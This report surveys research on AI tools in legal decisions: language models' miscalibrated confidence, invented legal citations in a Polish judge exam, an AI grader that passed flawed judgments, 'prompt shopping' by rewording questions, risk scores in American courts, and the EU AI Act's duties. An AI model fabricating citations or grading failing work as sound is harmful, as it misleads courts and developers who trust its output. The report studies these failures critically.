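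A model may sound confident even about a provision it hardly knows. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna's confidence on 1,000 questions about holdings, the legal rules that past decisions stand for. The model had to pick the right holding from a list and state its confidence. When none of the options was correct, it should have declined to choose, but it picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same questions.

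Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong ones. But finding the right threshold requires labelled cases, which are scarce for rare provisions. A model's stated confidence also differs from a classifier's probability, because it is generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

Tests outside law have found similar results. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. A court that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore get one whose confidence levels are less useful as warnings of error.

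### Judgments that only look right

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an official examination. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the examination to three language models under the same time limits as human candidates, and the official jury marked the results. The models could search past rulings and a commentary on every article of the Public Procurement Law, whereas human candidates had to rely on memory.

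GPT-4.1 got 74% right on the multiple-choice part. The written part required a full judgment, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a Polish model, 8. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that do not exist, such as an invented Article 514(4), and applied real ones to the wrong points. GPT-4.1 also discussed at length a legal problem that the case did not raise. Retrieval, which helped with difficult charges on CAIL2018, did not prevent these errors.

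The errors were hard to see. At first glance even the jury took the texts for valid judgments, and it worried that inexperienced lawyers would do the same. The models handled routine checks far better. In a separate test on 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and deadlines with about 98% accuracy. However, only about 4% of the appeals in the collection were late, so the test gives little evidence of whether the model would catch a late one.

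Karp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct analysis and had it mark the three judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions. A developer who used this grader to test a system would have approved all three judgments.

Newer models grade better when the questions are narrower. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three lawyers and three models marked 341 points in answers to legal research questions. The models agreed with the majority of the lawyers at least as well as the individual lawyers did. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of the points and wrongly failed 7.0%. This supports the method that Chen, Yeh and colleagues used for the Taiwanese essays, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each point in the official scheme separately. Five models reached the pass mark for lawyers, and none reached the pass mark for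 judges and prosecutors. However, the two graders were also among the models tested, and human examiners had marked the human candidates.

### Deciding a case and predicting the decision

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) avoided the risk of memorised outcomes by using an invented variation on a real war-crimes appeal. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided whether to uphold the conviction. The experimenters varied whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing it, and whether the defendant was portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic, though sympathy had no legal relevance.

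GPT-4o was given the case materials, with the longest documents summarised, and decided the case 25 times in each of its four versions. It was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges showed the opposite pattern and favoured the sympathetic defendant. A model can therefore apply the law more consistently than judges do when it is given the relevant law, but the Taiwanese models had to recall the law themselves.

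But a model that follows the law may be bad at predicting judges who do not. Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. The real judges had upheld the conviction 40% of the time in one version and every time in another. Posner and Saran suggest that the model relied on the fact that most appeals fail. If so, it predicted the base rate and ignored the facts of the case, as a classifier trained on skewed data may do.

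In a repeat of the original experiment with newer models, the decisions in 12 of 14 runs were closer to those of law students than to those of judges. GPT-4.1 was an exception, and it was also unstable. At one setting of temperature, which controls randomness, it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent said, and at a slightly higher setting it followed the precedent. The study covers a single case, so it cannot show how the models would do in other areas of law.

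### The same case in different words

A sentence predictor should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether language models do this in insurance disputes. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss, for instance by reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. The models gave consistent answers across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

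Some of these questions contain double negatives that also confuse people. Even after the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous in only 33% of combinations. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Most of the other models were small and had little training beyond predicting text, so the results probably overstate the instability of current systems.

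Six of the models each gave the same answer to more than 92% of the scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A user who tried only one case would not notice this and might take the answer for a judgment about the facts. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until it gets the answer it wants. A prosecutor or defence lawyer with access to a sentence predictor could do the same.

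### Adding formal checks

A language model cannot guarantee that its conclusions follow from stated rules, but a computer program can check whether they do. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system built on this idea. Its developers first translate articles of Chinese criminal law into logical conditions. Two language models then read the case, one instructed to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal, and each lists facts and relevant articles. Another model turns the lists into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. If they cannot, Z3 identifies the conflicting conditions, and the language models revise their lists up to three times. A final model writes the verdict and the sentence.

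In one example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. The system checked the clauses on drug trafficking, starting with the most severe, and chose the one for small amounts, which has a maximum of three years in prison. It proposed two years, while the court had imposed 14 months. The check keeps a sentence within the legal range but does not determine the right sentence within that range.

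On real Chinese cases, L4M had an F1 of 0.75 for the articles that define offences, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o alone. The gain was larger for general provisions, the rules on matters like surrender or repeat offending that apply across offences. L4M scored 0.35 on these, and the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.24. L4M's predicted prison terms were off by 17.3 months on average, slightly worse than Claude's 16.0. When the researchers supplied the correct articles, L4M's error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest in the test. The logic thus helps most when the correct articles have already been found, which is difficult for rare provisions.

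Chen, Cai and colleagues also tested whether the system responds to changes in the facts. They added a detail to a case description, such as the defendant's surrender, that should make another general provision apply, and counted how often the model cited that provision. L4M cited 56.25% of the affected provisions, DeepSeek V3 55.93% and GPT-4o 50.67%. Two models specialised in Chinese law cited 23.17% and 0%. The formal checks therefore made almost no difference here. If the language models leave out the surrender when they list the facts, Z3 never receives it and detects no error.

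The measure also does not penalise extra citations, so a model that listed every general provision in the code would score 100%. A stricter test would also insert details that should change nothing, such as the colour of the defendant's car, and count how often the predicted provisions changed.

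## Whether lawyers and judges notice errors: three American studies

Formal checks cannot catch a fact that a language model left out, so the last safeguard is the person who uses the output. Courts often rely on that person, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*, but the safeguard works only if the person reads the output and can tell when it is wrong. Three American studies examined what lawyers and judges did with predictive tools in their daily work. None planted errors to see who would find them, so their evidence on detection is indirect.

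### Software that public defenders did not use

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, and they often advise clients on whether to accept a plea offer. That advice depends on the sentence the court would otherwise impose. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders new software that predicts sentences and planned to measure its effect on their clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not estimate any effect.

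The researchers tested the algorithm against the defenders, who also took a prediction quiz, and the algorithm was more accurate, so poor predictions did not explain the lawyers' reluctance to use it. In long interviews, lawyers said that a new tool has to offer a great deal before they will change their routines, and many doubted that this one would. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even where it still predicted better than their intuition.

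This distrust is understandable but partly mistaken. A lawyer may know that a client has just started drug treatment, which may be missing from the software's data. But the software's measured error already includes cases with such missing facts, and it was still smaller than the lawyers'. The lawyer would usually do best to start from the prediction and adjust it for the treatment. However, if the quiz cases were written summaries, the lawyers had less information than they have about their own clients. An average over all cases is also a poor guide to accuracy on rare offences, where the lawyers' doubts may be justified.

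Abrams and colleagues also found that ethical questions about the algorithm's design can reduce trust. For example, if courts punish Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for the same conduct, a forecast that includes race will be more accurate, but a lawyer may not want to base advice on it.

David Abrams had proposed such an experiment in 2016, emailing public defenders to find an office that would test a sentencing tool on randomly chosen cases. The legal blog Simple Justice objected in *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) that defenders owe a duty to each client and cannot gamble with clients' lives to find out whether a tool works. This is a serious objection to making lawyers follow an untested prediction, but a weaker one to letting them see it, since their own forecasts are also untested.

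More recent interviews about language models point to other barriers. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 defenders for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, and the defenders mentioned costs and office restrictions. Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 defenders for *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, and a common worry was hallucination, in which a model produces invented facts or citations. That worry is well founded, since models invented provisions in the Taiwanese and Polish tests.

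### Risk scores in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia's sentencing commission introduced a points-based form for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills it in, so the judge receives the score without having to do anything. The points rank defendants by their risk of a new felony conviction within three years, and the commission set a cutoff to identify the 25% with the lowest risk. Their forms have a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which usually means probation, or a short jail term instead of prison. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

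Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges responded by comparing defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the tick. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2023), defendants just above the cutoff, who had no tick, received sentences about 1.75 months longer, with a margin of error of about 1.6 months either way. The average sentence was 10.7 months. An error in adding up the points could therefore add weeks to a defendant's time in jail, and the judge would see only an ordinary form without a tick.

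In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges granted the alternative punishment in only 44% of the cases where the form recommended it, and in 16% of the cases where it did not. These departures could mean that judges were catching errors, as could those in Malaysia, where judges departed from two recommendations in three.

Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building their own risk score from court records and checking whether it explained the departures. If judges were spotting the form's errors, they should have been more lenient with defendants whose risk was low on the second score, but they were not. This is only moderate evidence, because a score based on court records cannot reflect what a judge learns in the courtroom, such as a new job. A later version of the score also ranked only 59 of 100 pairs of defendants correctly, compared with 58 for the form,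 so there was little room for it to reveal the form's mistakes.

Age explained the departures better. The form adds 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more previous adult incarcerations, because young people reoffend more often. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The judges departed from the recommendation because they had a different goal, not because they thought the prediction was wrong.

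Some departures from the recommended sentence are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and recommendation, even after the researchers accounted for differences between judges. Among the judges who responded most to the form, racial disparities grew after the state introduced it.

The form also failed to reduce the share of nonviolent offenders sent to jail and prison, which was its purpose. The share stayed the same, while sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones. The form was meant only to recommend leniency, but judges seem to have read a missing tick as a reason to be harsher. Testing the software would not reveal this problem, because the points and the tick could both be correct. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety.

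Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In a state-wide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered them, and one judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Virginia's judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only added an option to the guidelines, so a judge could ignore it and choose the ordinary sentence without giving a reason. The commission therefore had no written record of what judges thought the form had missed.

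### The text box in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, in use since July 2020, had even less influence. It gives a defendant up to 18 points for factors such as age and previous convictions, and sorts the totals into low, typical and high risk. The judge doesn't see the points or the category. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants, as a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant's background, and "NA" for everyone else.

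For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it ever changing their decision. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than most. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

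Judges most often said the tool was no use to them. They already had settled habits about ordering reports, and in many counties the reports contained little they could not learn by talking to the defendant. Many did not know where the box was. One did not believe their county used the tool at all and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

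About half of the judges also worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and some raised concerns about racial bias. Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason, since several judges who ignored the box supported other risk tools, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Judges also had a practical reason not to follow the advice: a report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a minor sentence.

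The box would also hide a serious error. If a programmer swapped the low-risk and high-risk categories, much as the Dutch software swapped two of its formulas, the box would still show "Additional Information" for the same people, so no judge could detect the swap from the form.

One judge did know that the tool identified high-risk defendants less accurately than low-risk ones. The judge had learned this from an outside audit in 2019, not from using the tool. In that audit, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recommended dropping the high-risk category, but the commission kept it and raised its cutoff. Another judge, despite using the tool, wrongly believed that it favoured sex offenders.

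### Distrust in words and reliance in practice

Pruss criticises other researchers for assuming, without evidence, that officials rely uncritically on algorithms. Survey experiments give some support to that assumption. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025), Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues recruited 1,019 people with experience in law or policing, including judges, lawyers and paralegals. Participants made decisions about cases described to them, with advice from either an algorithm or a person.

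When predicting reoffending, participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to that of their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants, they relied more on facial recognition than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentence lengths, they gave the algorithm's advice as much weight as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's. Yet their written comments were sceptical of algorithms.

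The participants were not dealing with real defendants, and many did not work in criminal law. The experiments compared sources of advice and did not test whether people can tell good advice from bad. Still, they show that a professional who expresses doubts about algorithms may follow their advice anyway, so a court cannot rely on its judges' scepticism to protect against errors.

Much of the contrast with Pennsylvania may come from how the output reaches the user. The survey put the advice directly into the task. Dutch probation software did the same, and the officers' final judgement matched its faulty result in 78% of cases. The public defenders had to fit a new program into their working day, and Pennsylvania's judges had to find a box on a crowded form. If this explanation is right, one court could ignore a tool that another follows too closely.

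The size of a score also affects whether people pay attention to it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. The participants were not lawyers, but a judge who reads scores in the same way would overlook an error that turned a high score into a middling one.

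Together with the Dutch case, these studies suggest that users drop a tool when they can see its shortcomings, such as a missing fact or an unhelpful text box, but accept errors when the result looks plausible. Either way, the output goes uncorrected, because a defender who stops using the software does not tell its developers what it got wrong, and a probation officer who accepts a plausible percentage sees nothing to report. The evidence that users drop visibly flawed tools is stronger than the evidence that they accept plausible errors, because the American studies did not compare obvious errors with plausible ones. Researchers could do so safely by giving lawyers invented files, some with an absurd prediction and some with a believable wrong one, and counting how many of each they catch.

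People can sometimes compensate for a tool's faults. Pruss cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, where call staff reduced the algorithm's racial disparity by considering each family's whole situation. This improved the decisions but did not change the algorithm's scores.

The wider research does not settle whether lawyers and judges notice errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of AI-assisted judicial decisions and call the literature fragmented, with differing concepts and assumptions that make it hard to know what researchers have established. A randomised trial with Czech public prosecutors, which Ramos Maqueda (2025) registered as *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, should provide better evidence on how risk assessments change the sentences prosecutors recommend.

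### What it costs to ignore an accurate tool

Ignoring a tool leaves people with the errors of unaided judgement, even though it can seem cautious. Suppose a defender expects a client to get 24 months and advises accepting an offer of 18. If the software had correctly predicted 12 months, the client will spend six months longer in prison because the lawyer did not check the prediction.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when they predict which defendants will commit misconduct if released before trial, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation in which using an algorithm to decide pretrial detention cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. They think such simulations exaggerate the gains, because judges who release a risky 19-year-old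 may be lenient on purpose.

They simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed the form. In three of the four versions in the appendix, the share of defendants sent to jail or prison would have fallen by 7 to 19 percentage points, and in the other it would have risen by 5 points. But in the 2019 version of the paper, young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants would have risen by 15 points, compared with 4 points in reality.

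A tool that is better on average may also be much worse on rare offences, and then both using it for everything and rejecting it altogether are costly. In this invented example, rare offences make up 5% of a defender's cases, and the figures are the average error in months:

| Who predicts the sentence | Common offences | Rare offences | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 6 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Software | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |
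| Software for common offences, lawyer for rare ones | 4 | 8 | 4.2 |

A quiz covering all cases would show an error of 4.8 months for the software and 6.1 for the lawyer. But a lawyer who therefore always trusted the software would be off by 20 months for clients with rare charges, while one who never used it would do worse for the other 95%. The lawyer would do best by using the software for common charges and their own judgment for rare ones. This is possible only if the developer publishes the error for each offence, or if the software gives no prediction where it has too few cases.

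## Legal requirements before use: the EU AI Act and South Korea's plan

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, will require developers of many court and probation tools to declare how accurate the tools are, but not separately for each offence. The Act's main duties for these tools do not start until December 2027.

### Which tools count as high-risk

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems, including those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those that help law enforcement authorities assess whether a person will offend or reoffend. According to Recital 61, the Act lists court tools because of possible bias, errors and opacity.

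The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these categories to examples. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May, so they may still change. The guidelines classify probation services, prisons and criminal courts as law enforcement authorities, so a tool that predicts reoffending is high-risk when any of them uses it.

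| What the tool does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, or suggests text based on the outcomes of similar cases | High-risk |
| Reads the facts, selects laws and precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Estimates the risk of reoffending for probation officers, prisons or criminal courts | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a case is admissible | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming cases by type | Exempt |
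| Searches a case-law database and summarises the results | Exempt |
| Flags missing fields or inconsistent dates in a probation form | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings, or assigns cases by judges' workload | Outside the list |
| Helps a party's own lawyer | Outside the list |

None of the examples is a sentencing tool, but one like Malaysia's would almost certainly be high-risk because it helps a judge apply the law to the facts. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed) cannot avoid this classification by leaving the final decision to a person. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the classification, whereas the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* treated the judge's freedom to decide as a reason to allow a risk score.

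Some exempt tools can also fail on rare provisions. The Swiss benchmark for sorting cases had only six training examples on intellectual property, so a tool trained on them could easily send such a case to the wrong chamber. When a search tool leaves out the relevant provision, the user gets no sign of the error. The draft is also unclear about search tools. It exempts a tool that summarises search results, but one that identifies and summarises the relevant legal aspects of its sources is likely to be high-risk.

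Article 6 of the Act also exempts systems that detect departures from earlier decisions and are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Software that warns judges about unusual sentences, as some Chinese courts use, might qualify if it ran only after the judge had decided. If it profiled the defendant, it would be high-risk regardless. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

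The Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. In the Commission's view, the ban does not cover tools used on people who have been convicted or are reasonably suspected of a crime, because verifiable facts already link them to it.

### What the duties would have caught

Most duties fall on the provider, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Dutch probation service ran its own version of OxRec, so it would probably have counted as both.

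Article 10 requires training and test data that represent the people and setting the system is intended for, including the geographical setting. This would have ruled out the Malaysian rollout as announced, in which magistrates in Kuala Lumpur received recommendations based on cases from Borneo. The objection to OxRec's Swedish weights would have been weaker, because the service could have cited its test on Dutch data.

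Even representative data contains few cases under rarely used provisions, because it is as skewed as the court's caseload. A provider could train on every criminal judgment in a country and still have only five cases of some offence. Article 10 also requires providers to assess whether they have enough data and to identify gaps that prevent compliance. A careful provider would therefore list the offences with too few cases, but the Act sets no minimum.

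Providers must also check for bias, which may require data on ethnicity or other sensitive traits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also lets deployers use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions. The Dutch service could use this permission to test whether OxRec's neighbourhood question stands in for ethnicity, but the regulation does not oblige deployers to run such tests.

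Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider chooses the metrics. One neural network trained on CAIL2018 was 97.6% accurate but found, on average, only about a fifth of the cases under each charge, and a provider could declare the accuracy and leave out the other figure. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give separate results, where appropriate, for specific groups of persons, but the article does not mention legal provisions or offences. The wording fits traits such as age or sex better than a shared offence, though one could argue that people accused of the same offence are a group.

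Another part of Article 13 is a better argument for reporting accuracy by offence. The instructions must describe the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider that tested its system on a balanced set, as in the first Strasbourg study, could hardly present the result as the accuracy to expect in a real court. A shortage of past cases for some offences is also a foreseeable circumstance. However, a provider might be able to comply with a general warning that accuracy may be lower for uncommon offences, and a judge could not learn from that warning which offences to check.

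Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems before release against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Under this rule, the Malaysian developers would have had to set a pass mark before the launch in Kuala Lumpur, but they could have applied it to average performance across all offences.

The swapped formulas in OxRec were a programming error, and the relevant duty is quality management, under Article 17. The article requires test procedures before, during and after development, and clear responsibilities for staff. The Dutch service would have breached it, because it had too few software tests and nobody in charge of its algorithms. Proper tests would probably have found the swap. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, probably including many legal technology firms, use a simplified form of quality management.

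High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and deployers must store them for at least six months. That minimum is short for a tool that predicts reoffending within two years. A service that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to compare predictions with what people later did, or to recalculate old scores after finding an error. The Act also does not expressly require the logs of court and probation tools to include the answers that the officer entered.

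Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies and override the output, and it lists automation bias as a danger. The podcast that disparaged Dutch officers' judgement would be hard to reconcile with this article. But officers could already overrule OxRec, and its errors looked plausible, so human oversight would not have exposed them.

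Monitoring after release would probably have helped in the Dutch case. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, which would have meant the regular validation that the Dutch service never carried out. A private company might find this harder, because the duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement deployers, and the Commission's draft counts probation services and criminal courts as such deployers. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

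Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. Someone has to notice an incident first, so this rule cannot reveal silent failures, but it could speed up the response. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must also immediately correct, disable or withdraw it. Dutch officers kept using OxRec for more than half a year after the Inspectorate had reported its first findings. Neither rule requires the provider to warn the defendants concerned or the judges who have already read a wrong score.

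Under the EU AI Act, providers of court and reoffending tools check their own compliance. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body. Outside inspectors found OxRec's errors by reading its code, and the Act does not guarantee that anyone will do this before a tool is released. Reoffending tools are also registered in a non-public part of the EU's database, so defence lawyers will not be able to look them up there.

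### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter for courts and probation services are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data in tests for bias |
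| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

As of December 2026, no court or probation tool in the EU has to meet the high-risk duties. The regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains the articles on monitoring and incident reports. But those articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start in December 2027, so in practice the articles should take effect then too.

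Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, or from August 2030 if public authorities use them. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so if one court installs a tool in November 2027, the company can sell the same design to other courts in 2028 without further checks.

This leaves out distribution shift, which can occur when a tool is used on new cases without a design change. Under the same rule, Malaysia could have moved its tool from Borneo to Kuala Lumpur without triggering the duties, although extending it from two offences to 20 might have counted as a significant change.

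The exemption may also discourage thorough repairs. If the Dutch service brings back a corrected OxRec before December 2027, it will have until August 2030 to comply. Re-estimating all the weights after December 2027 could count as a significant change and make the duties apply immediately, while correcting one weight probably would not.

### Is a fixed formula an AI system?

The duties apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The Dutch Inspectorate concluded that OxRec meets this definition, but the probation service disagreed. Bijlsma and colleagues examined the arguments.

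Both sides accept that OxRec does not learn while in use, but an AI system under the Act does not have to adapt after release. The dispute is about inference, which includes deriving a model from data. The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec's developers had derived a model this way because they used Cox regression to estimate its weights from Swedish prisoners' records. It called this supervised machine learning.

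The main argument against calling Cox regression machine learning is that people decide in advance which traits count and how they combine, and the method only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, for example, young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that naive Bayes, a common method in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning. Methodologists mostly distinguish the two fields by purpose, with statistics explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases, as OxRec does.

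Separate Commission guidelines on the definition exclude very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that OxRec fits this exclusion, because no rule of thumb can reproduce its results. They read the guidelines as favouring a broad definition. But the guidelines are not binding and a narrower reading is defensible, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

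The Inspectorate also concluded that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI systems, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing because the tools also draw on statistical research. In their view, the Act's exception for rules written by people seems meant for simple software, such as a program that filters a customer database. Some risk tools can also be filled in on paper, without a machine.

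If OxRec is not an AI system, the service has none of the duties described above, although privacy law still applies. The Malaysian tool would also fall outside the definition if, as Khong and Ho suspected, it uses ordinary regression. Providers could then avoid the Act by choosing an older method whose errors are just as hard for a judge to see. But Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition could make the Act a law on statistics in general, affecting everyday methods in schools, banks and hospitals.

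On either reading, the definition is a poor guide to the risk of silent failure. OxRec's software faults arose when the service turned a published formula into a program, and they would have been just as harmful if people had chosen the weights themselves. The program that miscalculated release dates in Washington State applied rules written by people, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

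### South Korea's roadmap

In December 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap, a staged plan that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, reviewed Korean research on judgment prediction and found little connection between its legal and technical branches. No study in either branch has both an engineer and a jurist among its authors, and no legal study evaluates a Korean model.

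This separation could especially harm predictions for rare provisions. Engineers decide which charges to leave out of a dataset and which average to report, as they did for CAIL2018. A lawyer on the team might object that courts still hear cases involving the missing offences. Legal scholars who never evaluate a model lack the error rates they need to judge whether it is fit for use.

Choi and Oh propose that Korean datasets treat guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as three separate predictions. Jeong and Lee's results on South Korean acquittals show why guilt needs its own test. Separate scores would also reveal when a system predicts the right charge but a badly wrong sentence, as one did in the Chinese study that used invented cases.

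They also want constitutional principles, such as punishment according to guilt and the duty to give reasons, to guide the design from the start. Before courts use any tool, researchers should have regulated access to data and should build simple models whose predictions lawyers can follow, along with methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Such explanations could have revealed the Strasbourg model's reliance on paragraph numbers. Explanations are less useful when a model has never learned a rare offence. If the model chose theft instead, the explanation would list the facts that point to theft and give the judge no hint of the offence it missed.

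## Testing a sentencing predictor before use: a worked audit

Under the AI Act, providers will have to test court tools before release, but they can choose the metrics and the pass mark. This section uses an invented system, with invented results and standard statistical formulas, to show what a thorough audit involves. The system reads the facts of a criminal case, names the offence and recommends a prison term. It covers 40 offences, and its developer built it using 20,000 judgments from one country's courts between 2016 and 2025. One offence, damaging flood defences, has only 12 cases. The closest common offence, criminal damage, has 1,400 cases and much shorter sentences.

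### Counting the cases

The auditors start by listing the offences and the number of past cases for each:

| Past cases per offence | Offences | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 5 | 14,000 |
| 200 to 999 | 12 | 4,800 |
| 59 to 199 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 12 to 58 | 10 | 200 |

The ten rarest offences make up a quarter of the list but only 1% of the cases, so errors on them would hardly change overall accuracy.

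The auditors then compare the system's list of offences with the country's criminal code. If the code has 95 offences, the system has no output for 55 of them. They also check where the cases come from and find that all 12 flood cases are from one district court on one river. If several of the defendants took part in the same incident, their cases share most of their facts, so the 12 cases amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

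This step takes a day or two and needs no access to the model. It reveals which offences are missing or have little data, but it cannot show how often the system is right.

### Scoring each offence separately

The auditors need test cases that the model has not trained on. If the developer had trained on nine of the 12 flood cases, only three would be left for testing. Cross-validation avoids this. The auditors split the cases into ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat with a different test part each time until they have tested every case once.

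Suppose the system names the right offence in 94% of all cases and in all 12 flood cases. The second result is weaker than it looks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Test cases, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
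|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The system may therefore be wrong in up to 22% of flood cases. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, 93 with one error, or 124 with two. The courts see about 1.2 flood cases a year, so reaching 59 would take another 39 years.

Testing many offences at once weakens the results further. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the auditors should expect as many as two of 40 limits to be too low. To be 95% sure that all 40 are right, they can divide the 5% by 40 (a Bonferroni correction). The highest plausible error rate for the flood offence then rises to 43%, and showing a rate below 5% takes 131 error-free cases.

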